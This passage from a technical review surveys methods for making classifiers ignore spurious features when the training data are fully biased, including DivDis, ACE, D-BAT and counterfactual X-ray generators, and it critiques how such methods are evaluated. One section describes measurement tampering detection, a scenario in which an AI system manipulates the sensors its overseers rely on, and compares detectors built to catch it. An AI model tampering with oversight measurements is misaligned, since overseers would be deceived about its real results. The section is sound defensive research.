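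*Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks* (Karvonen et al., 2024) later automated the choice of features so that SHIFT could be used to test sparse autoencoders. It ranks the features by their effect on a second classifier that recognises the unwanted concept, then measures how much of the gap between the biased classifier and one trained on balanced data closes when the top features are removed. This makes it possible to compare many autoencoders, but training the second classifier requires labelled examples in which the unwanted concept varies independently. Someone with only fully biased data would still need a person or a language model to interpret the features.

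Concept ablation fine-tuning, which Casademunt, Juang and colleagues proposed in 2025, applies the same idea while a language model is learning. It tries to prevent the model from learning the bias, whereas SHIFT repairs a classifier that has already learned it. A person or another model first interprets directions in the model's activations and picks out the unwanted ones. Fine-tuning then removes those directions at every step, to make the model less likely to learn a rule that uses them. The tests included multiple-choice tasks in which an unintended cue fitted every training answer, and removing the concept shifted the models towards the intended rule.

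### Pairs that should get the same answer

A person can also state directly what the classifier should ignore, by supplying pairs of inputs that differ only in the bias feature. These are called invariance pairs. In the digit example, a pair might be the same 0 in red and in green. Training can then add a penalty whenever the classifier *f* treats the two differently:

$$\lambda\sum_{j}\big\lVert f(x_j)-f(x'_j)\big\rVert^2$$

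Here *x<sub>j</sub>* and *x′<sub>j</sub>* are the two members of pair *j*, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The pairs don't need class labels. A classifier that uses colour can still fit the training set, but every pair adds a penalty, so its total loss is higher than that of a classifier that uses shape.

*Invariance Pair-Guided Learning* (2025) uses such pairs to correct the direction of each training step instead of just adding a penalty. Its tests include a version of Waterbirds in which the training correlation is complete. The approach takes little work when the bias is easy to vary, as with colour. For age and gender, making the pairs is as hard as making good counterexamples, and the person has to know the bias in advance.

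### Mistaken teachers and inseparable features

The methods ask for different kinds of judgement, and a mistake has different consequences in each.

| Method | What the person has to judge | Effect of a mistake |
|---|---|---|
| CFKD | whether the class changed in each altered image | one image is lost or gets the wrong label |
| CFKD with DiDAE | whether each kind of change is relevant | all images with that change are affected |
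| SHIFT | whether each internal feature is relevant | the bias remains or useful information disappears |
| Invariance pairs | which differences never matter | the classifier learns to ignore something it needs |

In 2023, Bender and colleagues argued that CFKD is as robust to teachers' mistakes as ordinary supervised learning is to wrong labels. This is plausible for random mistakes. Suppose a teacher looks at 1,000 green 0s made from red 0s and wrongly accepts 100 of them as 1s. The 2023 version adds those 100 with the label 1, but the other 900 are correctly labelled 0. The 2025 version discards the 100, so it loses some images but gains no wrong labels. The opposite mistake is more harmful in the 2025 version, because if the teacher rejects a real change from a red 0 to a green 1, the program adds a green 1 labelled 0.

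Systematic mistakes are more serious. A toxicologist who also believes that large follicles are growing ones will accept altered images in which only the size has changed. The 2025 version then adds no correction, and feedback accuracy is high because the teacher and classifier share the same bias. Tests with an oracle trained on balanced data can't measure how often this would happen with real experts. Asking a second expert, or checking some altered images against a more reliable test, would be a better safeguard than collecting more judgements from the same person.

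Sometimes even a perfect teacher can't give a useful answer, because the features are hard to separate. Turning a young woman into a man may also make the face look older, and the teacher may be unable to say which age group it belongs to. The same difficulty arises inside a network. If the directions for the intended feature and the bias feature have a cosine similarity of *r*, removing the bias direction leaves a fraction

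$$\sqrt{1-r^2}$$

of the intended feature's original length. At *r* = 0.6, 80% remains, but at *r* = 0.95 only about 31% does. SHIFT can meet a similar problem with a single feature. One that is active on words about maternity wards says something about a person's profession and is also correlated with gender, so keeping it leaves some bias and removing it costs some accuracy.

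## Can one train several classifiers and choose among them?

CFKD and SHIFT use a person's judgement to correct a classifier that has already learned the wrong feature. Another approach is to train several classifiers that all fit the labelled data but rely on different features, and then have a person pick the right one. For the red 0s and green 1s, the aim is to get one classifier that uses shape and one that uses colour. Both fit the training labels, so choosing between them requires more information, and the correct label of a single green 0 is enough.

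Lee, Yao and Finn turned this idea into a method called DivDis, short for "diversify and disambiguate". Training several networks from different random weights isn't enough, because they usually learn the same easy feature. On Waterbirds-CC, using target labels to pick the better of two such networks gave a worst-group accuracy of only 36.0%. DivDis therefore also trains on unlabelled target data, which include some images where the features disagree.

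D-BAT, which Pagliardini and colleagues proposed in the same year, and ACE, the later method of Daniels and colleagues, use target data in the same way. With two classifiers, all three methods minimise a sum of the form

$$L(f_1)+L(f_2)+\alpha\,D(f_1,f_2)$$

where *L* is the usual loss on the labelled training data, α is a constant and *D* is a disagreement loss on the target data. The main difference between the methods is how they define *D*.

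### Three disagreement losses

DivDis tries to make the two classifiers' answers statistically independent, so that knowing one answer doesn't help to predict the other. Its loss is the mutual information between the answers:

$$D_{\text{DivDis}}=\sum_{a,b}P(a,b)\,\log\frac{P(a,b)}{P_1(a)\,P_2(b)}$$

Here *P*(*a*, *b*) is the share of target images that the first classifier labels *a* and the second labels *b*, and *P*<sub>1</sub> and *P*<sub>2</sub> are the shares for each classifier separately. A classifier that labels every target image "0" would also be independent of the other, so DivDis adds an optional term that keeps each classifier's predictions close to an expected mix of classes. The classifiers train together and share every layer except the last.

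D-BAT rewards disagreement on every target image. If *p*<sub>1</sub> and *p*<sub>2</sub> are the probabilities that the two classifiers give to class 1, the loss is the average over target images of

$$-\log\big(p_1(1-p_2)+(1-p_1)\,p_2\big)$$

The expression in brackets is the probability that the two answers differ. D-BAT trains separate networks one after another. It trains the first in the standard way and requires each later one to disagree with those before it.

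Lee, Yao and Finn chose to make the classifiers' predictions independent because two classifiers can disagree and still use the same feature. For example, a colour classifier and its exact opposite disagree on every image, yet both use colour. The training loss penalises the opposite classifier for getting every labelled image wrong, but this prevents the problem only if the disagreement loss doesn't outweigh the training loss.

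ACE, the "algorithm for concept extrapolation", makes the classifiers disagree on only some of the target images. The user first sets a lower bound on the share of images on which the features disagree. During training, the program then repeats three steps:

1. For each target image, it calculates the probability that the first classifier answers 0 and the second 1, and the probability of the reverse.
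2. For each of these two kinds of disagreement, it selects the *k* most probable images, where *k* follows from the lower bound.
3. It trains both classifiers to become more confident in these answers.

If *T*<sub>01</sub> and *T*<sub>10</sub> are the two sets of selected images and ℓ is the cross-entropy loss, the disagreement loss is

$$D_{\text{ACE}}=\frac1k\sum_{x\in T_{01}}\big[\ell(f_1(x),0)+\ell(f_2(x),1)\big]+\frac1k\sum_{x\in T_{10}}\big[\ell(f_1(x),1)+\ell(f_2(x),0)\big]$$

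The sum excludes the other target images. ACE's loss is low only if both classifiers are confident on the selected images, whereas independence doesn't require confident answers. Daniels and colleagues argue that requiring confidence moves the boundary between classes into regions with few images, where they expect the boundaries of human concepts to lie.

### Ten target images

The share of target images on which the features disagree is the mix rate. Suppose that the target data consist of ten digits. Here are three possible sets:

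| Mix rate | Red 0s | Green 0s | Red 1s | Green 1s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| 50% | 2 | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| 100% | 0 | 5 | 5 | 0 |

Suppose training has produced the desired pair of classifiers, one that follows shape and one that follows colour, and that both are 99% confident in every answer. The next table gives their disagreement losses, computed with natural logarithms and without DivDis's optional term.

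| Loss | Mix rate 20% | Mix rate 50% | Mix rate 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| DivDis | 0.18 | 0 | 0.60 |
| D-BAT | 3.14 | 1.97 | 0.02 |
| ACE, lower bound 20% | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| ACE, lower bound 40% | 4.64 | 0.04 | 0.04 |

If the shape and colour classifiers have a high loss as a pair, training can lower it by moving to a different pair. At a mix rate of 20%, the two classifiers agree on eight of the ten digits, and D-BAT penalises all eight agreements. Training can only lower the penalty if one classifier labels some red 0s as "1", although the labelled data contain a thousand red 0s labelled 0.

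DivDis has a milder version of the same problem. To be independent, the two classifiers would have to disagree on about five digits, but a shape classifier and a colour classifier disagree on only two, so the loss favours three more disagreements on ordinary red 0s and green 1s. At a mix rate of 100%, the shape and colour classifiers disagree on every digit. Each one's answer then determines the other's, and the loss favours a classifier that mixes the two features.

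With a lower bound of 20%, ACE selects one green 0 and one red 1 in all three sets. With a bound of 40%, it needs two of each. The set with a mix rate of 20% doesn't have that many, so ACE also selects ordinary digits and trains the classifiers to disagree about those.

Daniels and colleagues prove the general version of this result. Perfect classifiers for the two features reach the lowest possible loss under D-BAT only at a mix rate of 100%, and under DivDis only if the features are independent in the target data. Under ACE, they reach it whenever the lower bound for each kind of disagreement is no higher than the true share. Daniels and colleagues add that reaching the lowest loss is necessary but not sufficient, because other pairs of classifiers may reach it too. Perfect classifiers also reach the lowest loss under standard training, which has no disagreement loss and doesn't separate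 the features at all.

The mix rate that suits DivDis is 50% when the classes are balanced, but it can be lower when they are not. If 80% of the target digits are 0s, 80% are red, and the two features are independent, they disagree on 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 32% of the digits.

Benoit, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification*, used images to test this dependence. ("OOD", or "out of distribution", describes data that differ systematically from the training data.) Each image combined a handwritten 0 or 1 with a photograph of a car or truck. The label was the vehicle, and in the training data each digit always appeared with the same vehicle. D-BAT worked best when this pairing was reversed in all target images, and DivDis when it was reversed in half. At other proportions, accuracy fell by as much as 30 percentage points, and neither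 changing the weight α nor adding classifiers made up the loss.

They also worked out how these methods can fail, using linear classifiers on a square whose axes are the intended feature and the bias feature. Suppose the first classifier follows the bias feature. At a mix rate of 50%, D-BAT's second classifier becomes the exact opposite of the first, which contradicts the training labels. A version of DivDis that trains its classifiers one after another finds the intended feature at that rate, but at 100% its second classifier has a diagonal boundary that uses both features equally.

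### DivDis with 16 target labels

When training is finished, somebody has to choose. DivDis's default procedure sorts the target images by how strongly the classifiers disagree on them, has a person label the top 16 and keeps the classifier that gets more of them right. Labelling a random sample also works but takes more labels. Lee, Yao and Finn show that

$$m=\frac{2\,(\log 2N-\log\delta)}{\Delta^2}$$

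random labels are enough to pick the best of *N* classifiers with a probability of at least 1 − δ, where Δ is the gap between the error rates of the best and the second best. For two classifiers whose error rates are 30 points apart, 98 labels give a probability of at least 95%. This is a worst-case guarantee. In their experiment with digits and vehicles, 32 random labels were enough, and so was one label on an image where the classifiers disagreed.

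In that experiment, a person could also choose between the classifiers without any target labels. Heatmaps of a single training image showed that one classifier relied on the digit and the other on the vehicle. This works because the digit and the vehicle occupy separate halves of the image. A heatmap would probably not separate a digit's shape from its colour, since both occupy the same pixels.

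For the CC benchmarks, Lee, Yao and Finn used the original validation images as unlabelled target data, and used 16 labels to choose between two classifiers. The table gives worst-group accuracy. In the CelebA-CC rows, the first attribute is the label.

| Task | Standard training | Group DRO | DivDis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds-CC | 7.0% | 47.1% | 82.4% |
| CelebA-CC: open mouth / lipstick | 57.0% | 59.3% | 85.6% |
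| CelebA-CC: attractive / smiling | 41.1% | 61.3% | 68.5% |
| CelebA-CC: wavy hair / high cheekbones | 71.9% | 83.7% | 67.1% |
| CelebA-CC: heavy make-up / big lips | 23.0% | 21.7% | 73.5% |

These are large gains on photographs, where most methods that used only the biased training set did little better than guessing on conflicting images. The exception is wavy hair, where standard training already had a worst-group accuracy of 71.9%, so the network had probably learned mostly the right feature. DivDis did worse than standard training there, even though 16 labels should be enough to find the better of its two classifiers. The disagreement loss may have damaged a classifier that didn't need correcting.

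Lee, Yao and Finn also varied the number of target labels from 4 to 128. With only four, DivDis had a higher worst-group accuracy than two other methods that used 128. One added minority images to standard training, and the other, DFR, retrained the last layer on a balanced set. But DivDis also trained on all the unlabelled target images, which the other two did not use. This suggests that unlabelled target data can replace many labels if the features disagree often enough. They do in these benchmarks, where Daniels and colleagues put the usual mix rates close to 50%, about where DivDis works best.

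The gain was much smaller on the chest X-rays of collapsed lungs, where the drain is only a partial cue to the diagnosis. Lee, Yao and Finn used target data in which half of the images showed a drain. The area under the ROC curve (AUROC), the probability that a random positive example gets a higher score than a random negative one, rose from 0.717 to 0.737 for patients without a drain and stayed at about 0.90 for patients with one.

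### ACE at different mix rates

Daniels and colleagues compared ACE, DivDis, D-BAT and standard training on six datasets in which two features matched perfectly in training. The three simple datasets were points on a plane, digits joined to pictures of clothing, and digits joined to pictures of vehicles. The other three were Waterbirds-CC, a version of CelebA-CC with hair colour as the label and gender as the bias, and a language inference task in which negation words always marked contradictions. For each dataset, they set the mix rate of the target data to 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 100%. They ran ACE with lower bounds of 10% and 50%.

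The results mostly follow the pattern in the ten-image example. With a lower bound of 10%, ACE was the best method at a mix rate of 10% but got worse as the rate rose. With a bound of 50%, it was the best method at rates of 50% and above but did badly at lower rates. DivDis peaked at a mix rate of 50% and D-BAT at 100%. No single setting was best at all five rates, so ACE's advantage depends on knowing roughly how often the features disagree.

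The score in this comparison is the gain over standard training, averaged over both features. It measures whether a method found both features, such as shape and colour, but not whether a user could tell which classifier used which feature, because the researchers matched classifiers to features using labelled test data. D-BAT may have been at a disadvantage because it needs separate networks, each of which trained for half the total number of epochs with half the batch size.

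On ordinary Waterbirds, which has some counterexamples in training, ACE reached 70.9% worst-group accuracy with a lower bound of 50%, but only 53.9% with a lower bound of 10%. DivDis reached 67.7% and standard training 51.1%.

Daniels and colleagues suggest estimating the bound from unlabelled data by training ACE with many bounds and tracking the loss on held-out images. The loss should stay low until the bound exceeds the true mix rate. This signal was very strong on the datasets of joined pictures and moderate on the photographs. They list this step as a limitation because it takes many training runs and they chose the cut-off using information about the true mix rates and the test results.

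The other limitation they state applies to any method that rewards disagreement. Two classifiers can both fit the training labels and still disagree on target images because of something unrelated to either feature. If the target digits are slightly blurrier than the training digits, for example, one classifier could use the blur to decide when to give a different answer, and so reach a low loss without learning shape. Daniels and colleagues suggest reducing this risk by penalising differences between the network's representations of training and target images.

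### Detecting tampered measurements

Daniels and colleagues also applied ACE to measurement tampering detection. In one version of the task, an AI system must keep a diamond safe in a vault but might manipulate the sensors that people use to check on it. The detector must distinguish real successes from faked ones, but its labelled training examples all come from cases without tampering, where the features "the task succeeded" and "the sensors show success" always agree.

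ACE's target data consisted of unlabelled examples that might involve tampering, and about 10% of the apparent successes were fake. The researchers tested ACE on the diamond task with a 350-million-parameter language model and on generated stories with a 1-billion-parameter model.

In this task, one can choose a classifier without the target labels that DivDis needs, because the system is known never to tamper when the task has really succeeded. Whenever the two features disagree, the right answer is therefore "failure". Daniels and colleagues trained ACE for only that kind of disagreement, so it is known in advance which classifier should follow the real outcome.

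The best detector on both tasks was an existing method that looks for cases where the sensors contradict one another, with AUROCs of 0.985 on the diamond task and 0.961 on the stories. ACE came within 0.01 of it on the diamond task. On the stories, ACE clearly beat two simple baselines and DivDis but did worse than the best method. ACE ignores the individual sensors, so it might have an advantage when a system tampers with all of them consistently and leaves no contradictions, but the comparison did not include that case.

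### Generated images instead of target data

All these methods need target data in which the features don't always occur together, and such data may not be available. DiffDiv, the method in *Mitigating Shortcut Learning with Diffusion Counterfactuals and Diverse Ensembles*, instead uses images from a diffusion model trained on the same fully biased data as the classifiers. The disagreement loss doesn't use labels, so the generated images don't need any. This is an advantage over the translation networks in CDvG and BLADE, whose output is useful only if the original label is still correct for the translated image.

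The method relies on the claim that a diffusion model can produce combinations of features it has never seen. According to the paper, the model makes poor images early in training, with many apparent new combinations. The useful stage comes next, which the paper calls "originative", when the images look more like the training data but some still combine features in new ways. Later, the model reproduces the training data almost perfectly and new combinations become rare. If Diffusing DeBias trained its diffusion model for long enough, that would explain why it could rely on the model to reproduce the bias.

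To test the claim, the researchers trained a diffusion model on 34,998 drawings in which colour, orientation, scale and shape all matched. They then trained a nearly perfect classifier on drawings with every combination of features and used it to sort the generated images into familiar and new combinations. They repeated this for diffusion models with different amounts of training.

The share of new combinations is hard to interpret when the images are poor, because the classifier has to give every image some colour, orientation, scale and shape. Four features with three values each give 81 combinations, and only three occur in training. If the classifier answered at random, it would count 78 of every 81 images, or 96%, as new on average. The evidence is better for the middle stage, where the generated drawings include recognisable shapes in the wrong colour. For faces, the paper shows examples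 of new combinations but doesn't count them.

The researchers then trained ensembles of 100 networks on the drawings and on two sets of face photographs, using 3,000 generated images in place of target data. They tried five disagreement losses, including one based on DivDis. The table shows how many networks still followed the easiest feature under the loss that moved the most networks away from it.

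| Dataset | Easiest feature | No disagreement loss | Generated images | Real images with new combinations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drawings | colour | 100% | 89% | 84% |
| UTKFace | ethnicity | 100% | 77% | 62% |
| CelebA | pale skin | 100% | 91% | 86% |

Generated images had a clear effect, but at least three-quarters of the networks still relied on the easy feature. With the loss based on DivDis, only six of the 100 networks moved away from colour, two from ethnicity and none from pale skin. Real images moved more networks away from the easy feature in the best case, but the margin was wide only on UTKFace.

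A network that stops following the easy feature may still learn another one poorly. The paper counts a network as following whichever feature gives it the highest test accuracy, and that accuracy can be low. Disagreement raised the ensembles' average accuracy on the other features by 0.45 to 8.16 points. If the networks started near the 33% expected from guessing on the drawings, even the largest gain would leave them far from useful. Average accuracy also fell on held-out images that followed the training correlation, for instance from 92.0% to 81.6% in the UTKFace ensemble that moved furthest from the easy feature with generated images.

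A poor ensemble could still contain a good classifier, but the paper doesn't establish that one did. It reports that keeping a selected part of the ensemble raises accuracy by up to about ten points on the drawings, but it measured this on validation images in which all the features still matched. A network that uses only colour can score 100% on such images. The experiments therefore show that the classifiers are more varied, but not that one chosen to follow the intended feature is more accurate.

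DiffDiv also used some target data, choosing the weight of each disagreement loss with real images in which the features varied independently. For the diffusion model, it proposes choosing when to stop training by looking for high disagreement in the ensemble with a small loss of accuracy, which requires no such images. Broad ranges of training time gave similar results, so the exact stopping point may not matter much.

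### Architecture and the number of classifiers

Benoit and colleagues' criticism goes beyond the mix rate. They argue that disagreement by itself can't lead to the intended feature, because there are too many ways to disagree. Suppose that the right answers for four target images are 0, 0, 1, 1. Seven classifiers could give these answers instead:

| Classifier | Answers | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 1, 0, 0 | 0 of 4 |
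| B | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 2 of 4 |
| C | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 2 of 4 |
| D | 0, 1, 0, 1 | 2 of 4 |
| E | 1, 0, 1, 0 | 2 of 4 |
| F | 0, 1, 1, 0 | 2 of 4 |
| G | 1, 0, 0, 1 | 2 of 4 |

Any two of them agree on at most half of the images, so the set is very diverse, yet none is more accurate than random guessing. Benoit and colleagues prove that such sets, with almost twice as many classifiers as target images, exist in general. The proof doesn't show that training would find such a set, but it does show that the disagreement loss alone can't explain the cases where DivDis works with two classifiers. In those cases, the network's architecture, its pretraining or the way it learns must also steer the classifiers towards features that people recognise.

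Their experiments support this. They ran DivDis and D-BAT with a range of architectures and pretraining methods on Waterbirds-CC and Office-Home, which contains pictures of 65 kinds of object in different styles. The second-best choice of network was 10 to 20 points less accurate than the best, and no network was best on both datasets. Accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test of image recognition, didn't help predict which networks would do well. The network with the highest ImageNet accuracy did much worse than the best in every case.

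The best network can also depend on the target data. Benoit and colleagues constructed two unlabelled sets from the same collection of photographs and ran D-BAT with a plain feed-forward network and with a ResNet-18. With one set, the feed-forward network got 89.2% of the test images right and the ResNet 56.7%. With the other, the feed-forward network got 55.4% and the ResNet 77.0%. They designed the sets to produce this reversal, so the results don't show how common it is.

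More classifiers didn't compensate for a worse network. With the second-best network for DivDis on Waterbirds-CC, worst-group accuracy was 49.4% with two classifiers and 48.4% with five. For D-BAT it was 57.1% with any number from two to five. These figures assume that someone always picks the best classifier in the set, so training more classifiers didn't produce a better one.

Lee, Yao and Finn did find that more classifiers helped on Teney and colleagues' collages, in which four pictures all match the label. Going from two classifiers to four raised the best accuracy on the house numbers from 66.5% to 75.1% and on the clothing from 62.5% to 66.1%. This is compatible with the earlier result if extra classifiers help mainly when there are more features to find. But even with four classifiers, the best accuracy on the vehicles was 53.4%, barely above guessing, so one classifier per feature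 doesn't guarantee that each feature gets learned.

Daniels and colleagues don't discuss this critique, but ACE addresses part of it. Its adjustable lower bound lets users adapt the loss to the target data, as Benoit and colleagues had called for, though users still have to find a suitable bound. ACE's experiments don't address the choice of network, because all its tests on photographs used a ResNet-50. Benoit and colleagues suggest training each classifier in the set with a different architecture or pretraining method, so that the result depends less on a single choice.

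## How should methods for fully biased data be evaluated?

For standard training on fully biased Colored MNIST, Jung and colleagues report an unbiased accuracy of 12.53%, and Seo and colleagues report an accuracy of 0.56% on conflicting images only. The two networks behave almost identically, and the figures differ because the metrics are different.

If a share *s* of the test images is aligned, and a classifier has accuracy *a* on aligned images and *c* on conflicting ones, its unbiased accuracy is

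$$u = s\,a+(1-s)\,c$$

With ten digits and evenly spread colours, *s* is 0.1. A classifier that uses only colour has *a* = 100% and *c* = 0%, so *u* is 10%. For Seo and colleagues' network, *u* is 0.1 × 99.96 + 0.9 × 0.56, or about 10.5%. If Jung and colleagues' network got every aligned digit right, it got about 2.8% of the conflicting ones right. The real difference between the two networks is therefore about two points in both *u* and *c*, and different training settings could explain it.

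The choice of measure also changes how large an improvement looks. Here are Seo and colleagues' digit results on three scales:

| Measure | Standard training | BiasEdit | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conflicting accuracy | 0.56% | 91.28% | 90.7 |
| Unbiased accuracy, ten classes | 10.5% | 91.8% | 81.3 |
| Mean of aligned and conflicting accuracy | 50.26% | 93.95% | 43.7 |

Worst-group accuracy can't be calculated from conflicting accuracy. If two conflicting groups are the same size and average 60%, the worse one could be anywhere from 20% to 60%. But worst-group accuracy is never higher than conflicting accuracy, so the two can sometimes be compared. DivDis had a worst-group accuracy of 82.4% on Waterbirds-CC, so it classified at least that share of the conflicting birds correctly, compared with 58.28% for BiasEdit on fully biased Waterbirds. But DivDis used unlabelled target images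 and 16 target labels, so this result doesn't show that it is better for someone who has neither.

### Choosing a checkpoint

During training, researchers save versions of a network, called checkpoints, and later choose one to test. On fully biased data, ordinary validation images can't show whether a checkpoint uses shape or colour. According to Seo and colleagues, earlier papers chose the checkpoint that did best on the conflicting test images. This is the main threat to the validity of published results, because it relies on labelled counterexamples, which the problem is supposed to rule out, and takes them from the test set.

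Seo and colleagues report results under both rules. The table shows accuracy on conflicting images, then on aligned ones, for Waterbirds at a ratio of 0%.

| Method | Chosen on biased validation images | Chosen on conflicting test images |
|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 21.74% / 95.09% | 34.17% / 93.66% |
| LfF | 39.91% / 83.47% | 71.58% / 63.64% |
| LfF+BE | 63.11% / 48.37% | 75.02% / 38.18% |
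| DFA | 37.95% / 90.49% | 72.43% / 51.67% |
| SelecMix | 54.66% / 84.22% | 83.71% / 27.94% |
| BiasEdit | 58.28% / 91.49% | 69.03% / 83.07% |

Under the second rule, SelecMix has the highest conflicting accuracy, and BiasEdit drops from second to fifth among the nine methods tested. But this SelecMix checkpoint had largely learned to reverse the bias.

A classifier that always chose the opposite of what the background suggested would get every conflicting bird right and every aligned one wrong. It would score 100% on conflicting accuracy but only 50% on the average of the two accuracies, so averaging removes the advantage of reversing the bias. SelecMix's mean falls from 69.4% under the first rule to 55.8% under the second, which is below the 58.4% for standard training under the first rule.

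The mean can still be misleading if the classes are unbalanced. If landbirds made up three-quarters of both the aligned and the conflicting test images, a classifier that always answered "landbird" would get 75% of each right. The aligned and conflicting accuracies alone can't rule this out, so papers should report the accuracy for each of the four groups.

Choosing a model on test images can also find a real improvement. On BFFHQ, DeNetDM's conflicting accuracy rose from 49.13% to 62.80% under the second rule, while its aligned accuracy fell by less than a point. This brought its mean accuracy to 80.53%, almost the same as BiasEdit's 80.70% under the first rule. Someone comparing these figures from papers with different rules would conclude that the methods were equally good. When both methods use the same rule, BiasEdit leads by 6.6 points under the first and 3.8 points under the second.

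Even without reversal, picking the best of many checkpoints inflates the result by chance. If 100 independent checkpoints all have a true accuracy of 50%, the best of them will score about 56% on 500 test images. Real checkpoints from one run resemble each other, so the effect is usually smaller. Arora and colleagues trained BLADE for 150 epochs on the digits and 350 on Corrupted CIFAR-10, but they don't say how they chose the checkpoint. The simplest fair rule is to fix the length of training in advance and report the last checkpoint's result.

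### Validating on generated images

As another solution, Seo and colleagues suggest building a less biased validation set from edited images. This would provide counterexamples for validation without using any real ones, but it risks circularity because the same editor also makes the training images.

BiasEdit's classifier may partly be predicting the label associated with a person's gender in real photographs and the opposite label in edited ones. A classifier that always did this would score 100% on the validation set, which consists of real aligned faces and edited conflicting faces, but 0% on real conflicting faces.

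Using a different editor for validation would help against editing traces, but both editors may use the same superficial cues for age. Editing the aligned images too would make the traces uninformative. Each original and its edited copies should also be in the same split, because otherwise the classifier may recognise a face from training.

A small set of real conflicting images is a better check. With 100 such images, an accuracy of 60% has a standard error of about five percentage points. But the labels on those images are outside information, so a fair comparison would let the other methods use them too, for training or for choosing between classifiers.

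### Judging the counterfactuals

Final accuracy alone doesn't show why a method failed, so it also makes sense to evaluate the generated images. If a generator is meant to turn a red 0 green and the program keeps the label 0, there are four possible results.

| Generated image | Bias feature changed? | Intended feature kept? | What the image adds to training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green 0 | yes | yes | a correct counterexample |
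| Red 0 | no | yes | another aligned example |
| Green 1 | yes | no | a wrong label |
| Red 1 | no | no | a wrong label that also links red with 0 |

Papers should report how often each combination of outcomes occurs, because separate success rates don't determine how many images are useful. If the colour changes in 90% of images and the shape stays the same in 90%, anywhere from 80% to 90% of the images could be correct counterexamples.

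Xing, Rasal and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models*, evaluated their generator, RadCF, with four measures:

- Effectiveness is how often a separate classifier, the judge, detects the requested change. The researchers also used judges to check that other features stayed the same.
- Composition is how little the image changes when the generator is asked to change nothing.
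- Reversibility is how closely the image returns to the original after a change is made and undone.
- Realism is how similar the generated images are, as a group, to real ones.

None of these is enough by itself. A generator that always returned the original image would have perfect composition and reversibility. A generator can also score well on reversibility by hiding traces of the original in its images, like the faint patterns that CycleGAN used to reconstruct aerial photographs.

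The measured success of image edits depends heavily on the classifier used to evaluate them. Xing and colleagues used RadCF to add or remove signs of pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs), then evaluated the same images with six public classifiers. The success rate ranged from 32.0% to 47.2%, depending on the classifier. The ranking of different generators hardly changed, so these classifiers are more useful for comparing generators than for measuring absolute success.

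The judge must also be independent of the generator's training. One of the other generators in the study had been fine-tuned to satisfy a set of classifiers. Its success rate was 99.1% when measured by the researchers' own judge but only 63% to 77% when measured by the six public ones. It also had the worst realism score of the four generators in the main comparison for this kind of edit.

Some apparent failures are the judge's own mistakes. When RadCF changed the direction from which an X-ray was taken, the judges found the requested direction in 99.6% of images but the original effusion status in only 72.6%. Suppose that the effusion judge is wrong about 20% of images, whether or not an edit has succeeded. If effusion status really survives in a share *k* of images, the judge will report

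$$0.8\,k+0.2\,(1-k)$$

Setting this equal to 0.726 gives a *k* of about 88%. Testing the judge on unedited images would show how large a correction is needed.

Realism is a poor guide to how useful generated or edited images are for training. *To do(x) or not to do(x)* (Ibrahim, Evans and Kamnitsas, 2026) compared edited chest X-rays with ones generated from scratch. When only 1% of the training data had labels, the edited X-rays from one of their generators were more realistic by a standard measure. But training on them gave an AUROC of 0.837 in a test without added bias, compared with 0.872 for the X-rays generated from scratch. The researchers suspect that the edited X-rays were less varied, because they were all based on a small number of labelled originals.

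Someone who knows what the labels mean should check whether they are correct on a random sample of all the generated images. The sample should be taken before anyone discards bad images, and the person should judge each image before seeing its label.

### Probing a classifier with pairs

Xing and colleagues also used RadCF to test classifiers. An X-ray beam can pass through the chest from back to front or from front to back. Patients too ill to stand are more often imaged from front to back, so a classifier may learn to associate that direction with effusion. The researchers created ten levels of this correlation and trained a classifier at each. They then used RadCF to switch the direction in each test image and counted how often the predicted diagnosis changed.

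The share of changed predictions rose from 11% without the bias to 47% at the strongest bias level. AUROC on real images stayed between 0.72 and 0.84 for all ten classifiers, so it did little to reveal the problem. Paired probing is attractive for fully biased data because it needs no real images in which the features conflict, but the generator must still be able to change one feature without changing the other.

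The 11% shows that edits can change a prediction even when the training data give the classifier no reason to use the direction. A random-change control would measure this effect at every level by making an unrelated change of similar size, such as a shift in brightness, and comparing how often the prediction changes. The SHIFT experiments used a control of this kind when they removed random features.

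Xing and colleagues then added images to the training data in which the direction was switched. At the strongest bias, 11.5% of predictions changed, compared with 59.3% without the added images. The 59.3% doesn't match the 47% from the probing experiment, so results from the two experiments should not be combined. If RadCF made both the training images and the probes, the classifier may have learned to ignore only RadCF's version of the change, not the real one. A different generator, or real pairs of X-rays from the same patient, would test this.

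The training data in these experiments are probably not fully biased, because one of the compared methods duplicates images with rare combinations, which is possible only if the data contain some.

### From 5% to 0% on chest X-rays

Ibrahim and colleagues did reach full bias. They selected chest X-rays so that sex correlated with effusion, up to the point where every man in the training set was healthy and every woman had an effusion. They trained image generators on the same biased data and, for each real image, added a synthetic one that reversed the correlation. They did not select the test set this way. The table shows the AUROC for one of their three kinds of generator, with all labels available.

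| Bias-conflicting ratio | Real images only | With images generated from scratch | With edited real images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (no correlation) | 0.914 | 0.918 | 0.916 |
| 20% | 0.864 | 0.873 | 0.876 |
| 10% | 0.851 | 0.835 | 0.850 |
| 5% | 0.818 | 0.831 | 0.843 |
| 0% | 0.503 | 0.518 | 0.527 |

At a ratio of 5%, the classifier worked fairly well, and the edited images improved it modestly. At 0%, it was hardly better than guessing, with or without synthetic images. A study that tested no ratio below 5% would have missed this failure.

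The generators received labels for both sex and effusion, so they didn't have to discover the bias. But at 0% the two labels always changed together, so the generators probably couldn't learn from them which parts of the image were related to sex and which to effusion.

The first row is a useful control because it has no correlation to reverse, so synthetic images can only help by adding data. They made almost no difference there. With labels for only 1% of the data, however, synthetic images raised AUROC by 0.036 to 0.089 across all the generators when there was no correlation, compared with only 0.010 to 0.034 at a ratio of 5%. Much of the improvement with few labels may therefore come from having more training images, not from removing bias. The synthetic sets were all the same size, but the classifier trained on real images alone had half as many images. Seo and colleagues' test with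 a reduced training set avoids this problem.

### Several biases at once

A method that removes one bias can make the classifier rely on another. Two classes and two binary bias features make eight groups, and fully biased data fill only two of them. Each additional binary bias feature doubles the number of groups.

Arora and colleagues' digits with two colours, though not fully biased, show why all the combinations matter.

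| Left colour | Right colour | Standard training | LfF | BLADE |
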